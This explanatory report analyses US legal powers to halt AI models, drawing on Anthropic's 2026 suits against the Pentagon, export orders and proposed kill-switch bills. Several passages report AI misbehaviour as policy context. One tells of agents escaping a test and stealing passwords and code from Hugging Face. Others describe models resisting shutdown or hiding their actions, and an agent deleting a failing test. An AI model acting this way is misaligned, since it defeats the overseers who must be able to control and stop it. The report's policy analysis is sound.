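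The usual form of interim relief is a preliminary injunction, which blocks an order until the judge decides the case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over Navy sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that a challenger must show four things:

1. It will probably win the case.
2. It will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of hardships is in its favor.
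4. An injunction is in the public interest.

When the government is the defendant, judges combine the balance of hardships and the public interest into one question. Appeals courts use nearly the same test when a company asks them to suspend an agency's decision.

Irreparable harm is harm that a later payment can't put right. Lost sales usually don't count, because the loser of a lawsuit can pay damages. But companies can rarely recover lost sales from the federal government, so courts often count them in suits against it. A halted developer could therefore show irreparable harm fairly easily. It would have more difficulty showing that the balance of hardships favored it. Officials would say that people might die if the model were restarted, and the judge might have only days to assess that claim.

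### Anthropic's two suits against the Pentagon

On February 27, 2026, Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic," and told his department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He formally applied the label on March 3 under two statutes.

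None of this halted a model, and the public could still use Claude. But the two suits Anthropic filed on March 9 are the best available guide to how judges would treat a halt order, because the government was making an urgent national-security claim against an American AI developer.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
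| Interim relief | Granted on March 26 | Refused on April 8 |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, September 25, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction in force | Exclusion in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. It blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the formal label, but the department could still stop buying Claude by lawful means. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, and the two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

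In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the exclusion, although they agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. They did not consider who was likely to win. They sped up the case, but their decision still came 200 days after Anthropic filed.

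The final rulings differ mainly because the statutes differ. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. Section 4713 refers to "any person," and the majority thought it enough that Anthropic's way of training Claude could limit military operations (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Section 4713 also requires malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

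Anthropic petitioned for rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed the petition on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

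Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government "only had to win once" to put Anthropic's customers at risk. The same would be true of a halt order. Officials could base the order on both export law and IEEPA, and the developer would have to defeat both grounds before it could restart its model.

### Arguing that the statute doesn't allow the order

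A developer's simplest argument is that Congress never gave officials the power to order a halt. It would challenge the June export letter by arguing that answering a customer's question does not export the model, and a DPA order by arguing that leaving chips idle does not allocate them. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling also shows that a president can lose this argument in a declared emergency.

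The government would reply that judges should be reluctant to overrule officials on national security. That argument worked in the D.C. Circuit. Steptoe reports that the majority read unclear parts of Section 4713 in the government's favor and asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. At the May hearing, one of the majority judges, Neomi Rao, called the AI model "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A judge who thinks nobody can predict what a model will do may find almost any precaution reasonable.

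### Skipped procedures and the exemption for export controls

Under the APA, an agency must follow the procedures that Congress set and give reasons that fit its evidence. Hegseth's department did poorly on both. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin noted that the government's whole explanation was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The department also admitted procedural errors. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department had skipped mandatory steps under Section 4713 but called the error harmless. A court may therefore leave an order in place despite a clear procedural mistake.

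A challenger has far fewer legal grounds for contesting an order issued under export controls. The Export Control Reform Act exempts actions taken under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the rules on public comment and hearings and the provisions that let judges set agency decisions aside. Congress has put similar exemptions in export law since 1949. The usual justification is that these decisions involve foreign policy and military secrets, and that advance notice would give buyers time to get the goods out.

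A company can still claim that an export order violates the Constitution or goes completely beyond the statute, but the second claim is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged the Commerce Department's decision to put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labor. Because the company could not use the APA, the D.C. Circuit required it to show that the department had violated a clear and specific limit on its powers, and the company failed to do so. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass in football, which rarely succeeds.

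This weakens what would otherwise be the best argument against the June order. A judge might think that answering questions is probably not an export, but that the statute doesn't clearly forbid Commerce's reading. That judge could rule for the developer in an APA case, but the government would probably win under the stricter test.

### Seeing the evidence

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. The leading case is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. In September 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects but did not show it any evidence.

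In Ralls v. CFIUS, the D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls could bring a due-process claim even though the statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but not to see classified material. A halted developer could use the same argument against an export letter, even though actions under the Export Control Reform Act are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act.

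Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why it matters that a company can see the evidence against it. The department warned in a memo that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic learned this only after it sued. It then showed that it can't reach a model once the department has installed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. A short exchange of letters could have cleared this up in February. Lin relied on *Ralls* and on an August 2026 D.C. Circuit ruling for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, which required the government to give a company notice before labeling it a security risk.

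The government can reply that an emergency leaves no time for a hearing beforehand. Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify holding the hearing afterward, for instance when suspected terrorists might move their money. Almost any judge would accept a later hearing if AI agents were attacking hospitals. The June order is a closer case. Officials could say that Amodei gave his side in three phone calls. Anthropic could answer that officials also had time to email Amazon's findings.

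The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due-process claim in September, weeks after its ruling for Hesai, so companies can't be sure how much notice they will get. A developer that wins on due process may not get its model back in service, because officials can disclose the evidence, read the developer's reply and issue the same order again. Ralls won the right to see the evidence almost 22 months after Obama's order, and settled with the government the following year.

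### Code, chatbots and free speech

American courts have treated computer code as speech since the 1990s, when the government used export rules to restrict encryption. The rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a license before publishing the source code of an encryption program he had written. A three-judge appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this violated the First Amendment. The full court withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court reached a new decision.

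In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it. The judges reasoned that the law targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. Model weights look more like the DVD program than like Bernstein's code, because people can't read them and mostly want them for what they do.

It is less certain that a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said in a lawsuit against Character Technologies that she was not prepared at that early stage to treat a chatbot's words as speech. She did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, and a halted developer would probably make the same argument.

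The government would cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. They applied a fairly lenient test, under which a law that isn't aimed at a particular message must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The law met this test because the government had a good reason to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users.

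Officials could argue that a halt order, like the TikTok ban, targets a danger rather than a message. But Congress passed the TikTok ban after years of failed negotiations with the company, whereas a single official might issue a halt order after a day of discussions. The justices also stressed that their TikTok ruling was narrow.

A free-speech claim would probably be strongest against an order that restricts much more than the dangerous use. Hundreds of millions of people were using Fable to write, study and program, while officials were worried about one way of getting it to work on security flaws. A judge might ask why officials could not have ordered Anthropic to block that use and leave the rest alone. The claim would be much weaker if the developer had no reliable way to separate the dangerous use from the others.

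### Asking for compensation

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. If the government took over a data center, it would probably owe compensation. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses at a coal mine that federal officials had seized during the Second World War to prevent a strike.

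The closest precedent for ordering a model switched off without taking possession of anything is probably *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), which is unfavorable to developers. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close so that their equipment and workers could go to more useful mines. The owners sought compensation, and the Supreme Court refused it, partly because the government had never occupied or used the mines. Developers could answer that the mines closed during a world war, and that judges might expect more from a government in peacetime.

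Customers have an even weaker claim. In the First World War, the government took a steel company's entire output for a year, and a buyer with a valuable contract for some of that steel received no compensation (*Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States*, 1923). A business that had built its product on Fable would be in much the same position.

Even a good claim for compensation would not get a halted model running again quickly. Companies must normally bring large claims of this kind in the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money and does not suspend orders. The prospect of a large payout might make officials more careful, though.

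### Proving retaliation

A company can also argue that officials are using the danger as an excuse to punish it for its opinions. It must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same anyway.

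Anthropic had unusually good evidence of retaliation. Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance" and Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs." The measures came one day after Amodei publicly criticized the department's position. Meanwhile, the department kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic, even though it had called the company dangerous, and told it "we are very close here." The government argued that it had objected to Anthropic's contract terms, not its statements. Lin answered that the terms had been in place for two years, during which the department had given the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work. She ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation.

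The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the same events, deciding that the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief in Washington supporting the government, makes a related criticism of Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth told defense contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that his order had no basis in any statute.

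A developer facing a halt order would rarely have such strong evidence, because a careful official would describe the danger without insulting the company. Lutnick's June letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a judge would want more than a suspicion that the government was hostile to the company.

### The suit over the June export order

Anthropic never sued over the order that took Fable and Mythos offline, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued in the federal trial court in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable and said the shutdown was causing it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion planned to ask for a preliminary injunction. No ruling in the case is known.

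Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, a claim the Harvard Law Review calls arguable. But the protection for such materials comes from IEEPA, and Lutnick had relied on export law.

Anthropic was already suing the government in two courts, but in June negotiating was probably the better choice. ECRA's exemption from the APA made a legal victory unlikely, and a lawsuit would not have been quicker. If Anthropic had sued on the Monday after the order and the judge had moved as fast as Judge Lin did in March, an injunction would have come around July 2, but Lutnick lifted the restrictions on June 30.

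The government had also offered Anthropic a way out. Sacks wrote that officials hoped the company would fix the problem and that Fable would go "back into general release," the Los Angeles Times reported. Anthropic had a planned stock-market listing to protect as well. It had confidentially filed draft papers on June 1, according to News Anyway (2026), and investors tend to dislike an open-ended legal fight over a company's best products.

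If a company negotiates and officials lift the order, a judge will normally dismiss the case as moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide. The next company to receive such a letter then knows no more about whether it is legal than Anthropic did. A company may also agree to something that no statute requires, as Anthropic did when it promised to cooperate with officials on "releases."

There are two exceptions to mootness. A court can decide a dispute that is likely to recur but ends too quickly to litigate. It can also refuse to dismiss a case when the government voluntarily stopped the challenged action but might resume it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List and said it would not put him back based on the information it had. The Supreme Court let his case continue because this did not show that the government would not list him again.

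Legion could make a similar argument. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented," wording that would allow him to reach a different view later. Legion could also cite Kessler's warning in July about companies that don't cooperate voluntarily. The government could answer that Legion is only speculating that another order would affect the same customer.

### Customers and researchers as challengers

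Customers may be more willing to sue than developers because they usually have less to lose by annoying the Commerce Department, and some, like Legion, depend on a single model. In 2020, WeChat's users stopped a ban that the app's owner had not challenged in court. A customer has to show that the order harmed it and that winning would remedy the harm. Legion could probably show both, since Anthropic wanted to restore the service.

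But a customer's victory might restore access only for that customer. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that judges should generally block a policy only as far as necessary to protect the people who sued. It left open whether the APA lets judges cancel an agency's decision for everyone, but ECRA's exemption would probably rule that out for an export order. Other businesses would have to sue separately or hope that the government dropped the order.

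American researchers could rely on the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information as well as to speak. A university group studying how Fable handles security flaws could argue that the order stopped its work and that it could not use another model instead. The government would answer that a researcher has no right to a particular company's product. Foreign researchers abroad, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute, have a weaker case because the Supreme Court has held that foreigners outside the United States have no rights under the Constitution.

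### Slow review and hasty review

Courts can fail by taking too long to lift a wrong order or by blocking a right one. In the cases so far, delay has been the more common problem. Tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down had stayed in force for more than ten months. The D.C. Circuit left Anthropic's exclusion in place for half a year before ruling on it. Judges who decide quickly also work with poor information. When the D.C. Circuit refused interim relief in April, it still had to ask both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery.

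A judge who doubted the government's evidence about a model could let it back online days before criminals used it to shut down a hospital. No court is known to have blocked a halt order that later proved justified, but courts have had few opportunities to do so. Officials may have information that they can't put in a public filing, although judges can read classified evidence in private.

Judges could reasonably act faster for a hosted service than for a planned open release, because they could reverse a mistaken ruling on a hosted service. Anthropic took Fable offline within five hours, so a judge who wrongly restored a similar model could correct the error the same day, though not any harm done in between. Nobody could correct a ruling that wrongly let a developer publish a model's weights. Judges could also restore part of a service while the case went on, as Lutnick did on June 26.

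## What proposed shutdown laws would add to the existing powers

Lawmakers could settle many of these disputes by passing a statute that mentions AI. As of the start of December 2026, neither Congress nor California had given officials the power to halt a model, but four proposals from that year would do so.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is the only one of the four with a bill number. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before January 3, when this Congress ends and unfinished bills lapse. If it lapses, he could reintroduce it with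 better prospects, because Democrats take control of the House in January and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

On November 19, Representative Sara Jacobs and two colleagues, one of them a Republican, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. They had not yet introduced the bill and were asking for comments, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, makes recommendations, which the state summarizes in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). State legislators can introduce bills based on the report from December 7. Anthropic wrote the fourth proposal and has shared it privately with members of Congress, none of whom is known to have introduced it. The law firm Baker Botts describes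 it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act outline | California report | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has occurred, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions or causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | "Serious and immediate danger" | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing human control | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape |
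| Decider | Homeland security secretary | Not named in the announcement | State officials | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Addressee | Companies that sell access to very expensive models | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of the most advanced models | The largest developers |
| Speed | Immediate | Not given in the announcement | Immediate | Once the judge rules |
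| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Civil penalties | Not given in the state's summary | Contempt of court, as for any injunction |
| Review | The secretary, then the D.C. Circuit, with no automatic pause | "Due process," without details | A court, which can suspend the order | A judge decides before the halt |

All four proposed laws would let officials act on the danger from the model itself, without first finding a foreign customer, a shortage or a threat of war. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires an incident that "has occurred." If a test showed that a model could help design a pathogen, the secretary would have to wait for an incident before acting. California's officials could act before any harm.

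Anthropic's draft would also remove powers the government has now. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, it would bar every department except Commerce from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, and Commerce would have to go through the judge. That would rule out another department's order under the Defense Production Act, and probably another letter like Lutnick's, at least if the letter was meant to take a model offline entirely. Lieu's bill would leave the older powers in place.

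### A switch that has to exist before the emergency

An emergency order can require only what the company is able to do. In June, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and in July, OpenAI at first missed one version of the model it was shutting down. No emergency power solves this, because an official can't make a company build a better shutdown system within hours of signing an order.

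Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, end all user access, and block particular accounts or patterns of use. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version. Companies would operate these controls themselves, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government would get no direct access to their servers. If Anthropic had been able to switch off only Fable's code-repair abilities, officials could have demanded that without cutting off everyone else's access.

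The bill expressly requires an audit only after a company reports that it has obeyed an order. Unless the department's rules required a drill, officials might discover during an emergency that the switch didn't work. California's report is better on this point because developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and outside experts would verify their plans.

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a powerful model, to be able to shut it down completely. Newsom vetoed the bill. His September order revived the idea two years later, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation, new safety regulations* (2026).

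### Order first or court first

California and Anthropic disagree about whether a judge should approve a halt before it starts. Under California's proposal, the order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. CalMatters reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Under Lieu's bill, the order would also take effect before any review. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the model would stay off in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issuance.

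Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a similar bill in September. It would let the government block a model's release, and the company would have to go to federal court to challenge the decision, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Anthropic has consistently preferred that a court be involved first. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the company wanted California to be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. It had also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power in the senators' bill, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, which cites Punchbowl.

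The argument for letting officials order a shutdown before going to a judge is speed. Agents can take over a company's servers within hours, as they did at Hugging Face, and officials who have just learned of an attack may not have their evidence ready. If they wrongly halt a hosted model, the developer can switch it back on, whereas the harm from waiting may be permanent.

Officials who have to go to court before halting a system must put their evidence in writing. In June, officials described Amazon's findings to Anthropic by phone, but a judge would probably have asked to see the report. Courts can also act quickly by issuing temporary restraining orders.

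An order that takes effect before court review could keep the developer's model off for months while judges deliberate, whereas requiring court approval first leaves the public exposed until the judge rules. Ordering first seems better when agents are already attacking hospitals, and going to court first seems better when the evidence is a disputed test result. One compromise would be an order that takes effect immediately but lapses after a few days unless a judge confirms it. British emergency regulations work in a similar way, with Parliament in place of the judge. None of the four proposals is known to include such an order.

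The threshold in Anthropic's draft may restrict officials more than the judge does. They would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused harm on that scale. Past incidents don't settle whether the draft would work, because it covers future risk, but officials would have to persuade a judge to expect more harm than any disclosed incident has caused.

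Charlie Bullock of LawAI has been the draft's sharpest critic. On November 30, Amodei published an essay on AI legislation that, according to Common Dreams, supports a government power to block models that fail independent safety tests. Bullock called it "a very good essay" but said the only federal bill Anthropic had backed did none of what the essay describes. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws. Amodei wrote that he intends to make passing such laws one of his top priorities, so a fair test will be whether Anthropic supports a bill with a lower threshold than its own.

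### A model that nobody outside the company uses

Lieu's bill would probably not cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. It applies to companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, and a company earns nothing from a model it has not released.

Read strictly, the revenue test would also exclude new public models. Anthropic launched Fable in June 2026, so Fable had no revenue in 2025 and the bill would not have applied to it until 2027 at the earliest. The sponsors presumably meant to count revenue from a company's whole AI business, but the text doesn't make this clear. The secretary could fix both problems, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year.

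California's proposal is much better suited to models that are still inside a company. Independent testers would examine models during training, so officials would be more likely to learn of a dangerous one. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. If a company's model was writing most of the code for the next one, officials might be able to restrict that work without proving that a catastrophe was close.

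The part of Anthropic's draft that bars other departments from acting mentions internal use, which suggests that a judge could halt an internal model if the threshold were met. The draft also requires outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft.

### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in response to the Hugging Face attack, but its definitions may exclude that attack. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Broadband Breakfast notes this problem and adds that the model was unreleased.

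Government lawyers could argue that the agents were no longer being tested once they broke into Hugging Face's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and those servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill does not define "other structured testing" this way and that the agents were still working on their assigned task. The government's reading seems better, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding that a test ends when the system leaves the test environment. The department could not make this change in its annual update, which covers only the definitions of companies and technology.

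Reporting deadlines might have mattered more than the power to halt. Under the 15-day deadline in Lieu's bill, OpenAI could have waited until July 12, the second day of the attack, to report its June 27 internal alert. California's report recommends a 48-hour deadline, which would have required a report by June 29. Either deadline would have helped only if OpenAI had recognized the alert as a reportable incident, but its staff let the test continue.

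Under California's proposal, the agents' escape would probably have shown a serious risk of losing human control. But by the time anyone knew whose agents they were, OpenAI had already stopped the tests itself, so the state would not have had to force it to stop. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that agents that had stolen passwords and code might soon cause $1 billion in damage.

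### Objections to the proposals

A president could use a shutdown power to punish a company he dislikes. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical worry. *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (Mayrell, 2026) quotes Judge Lin calling the measures "Orwellian" and finding it "deeply troubling" that the department thought a vendor who questioned it could become an adversary.

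Supporters of new laws can argue that officials already have powers they could misuse. Lutnick's letter required no report to Congress, and export law blocks most court challenges. Lieu's bill would require officials to report every order to Congress and keep their response proportionate to the incident, and it would allow challenges in the D.C. Circuit. These are improvements, but an official with a grudge could still use the older laws. The bill's triggers are also very broad. They include a model pursuing any goal its developer didn't intend, which might describe a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If even a few of those qualified, a secretary could choose which company to act against.

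Halting a model would also hurt the businesses that depend on it, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises. The option of moving them to an earlier model would help some of them. Lieu's bill has no liability shield like those in IEEPA and the DPA, so a developer that obeyed an order might still have to defend lawsuits from its customers.

State and federal orders could also conflict. California might order a model halted while the federal government wants it kept running, perhaps because the military uses it. The Defense Department could then place a priority order for the service under the DPA, and a valid federal order would normally prevail over a state one.

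Representative Lori Trahan said that no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, replied that developing advanced models is plainly interstate commerce and needs one federal law. Both statements appear in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Ball is probably right that a national rule would work better, but that is a weak reason to block California's before a national one exists.

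Jacobs and Lieu both want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Even if California kept a shutdown power, it might then lose much of the information needed to use it. By contrast, Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be largely free to adopt stronger protections.

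Others think shutdown powers are too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argue that judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They were criticizing Amodei's plan, but their argument also applies to a halt that depends on convincing evidence. The argument is weaker when a system has already broken into something, because officials then don't need to predict what it might do. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to avoid the problem by banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.
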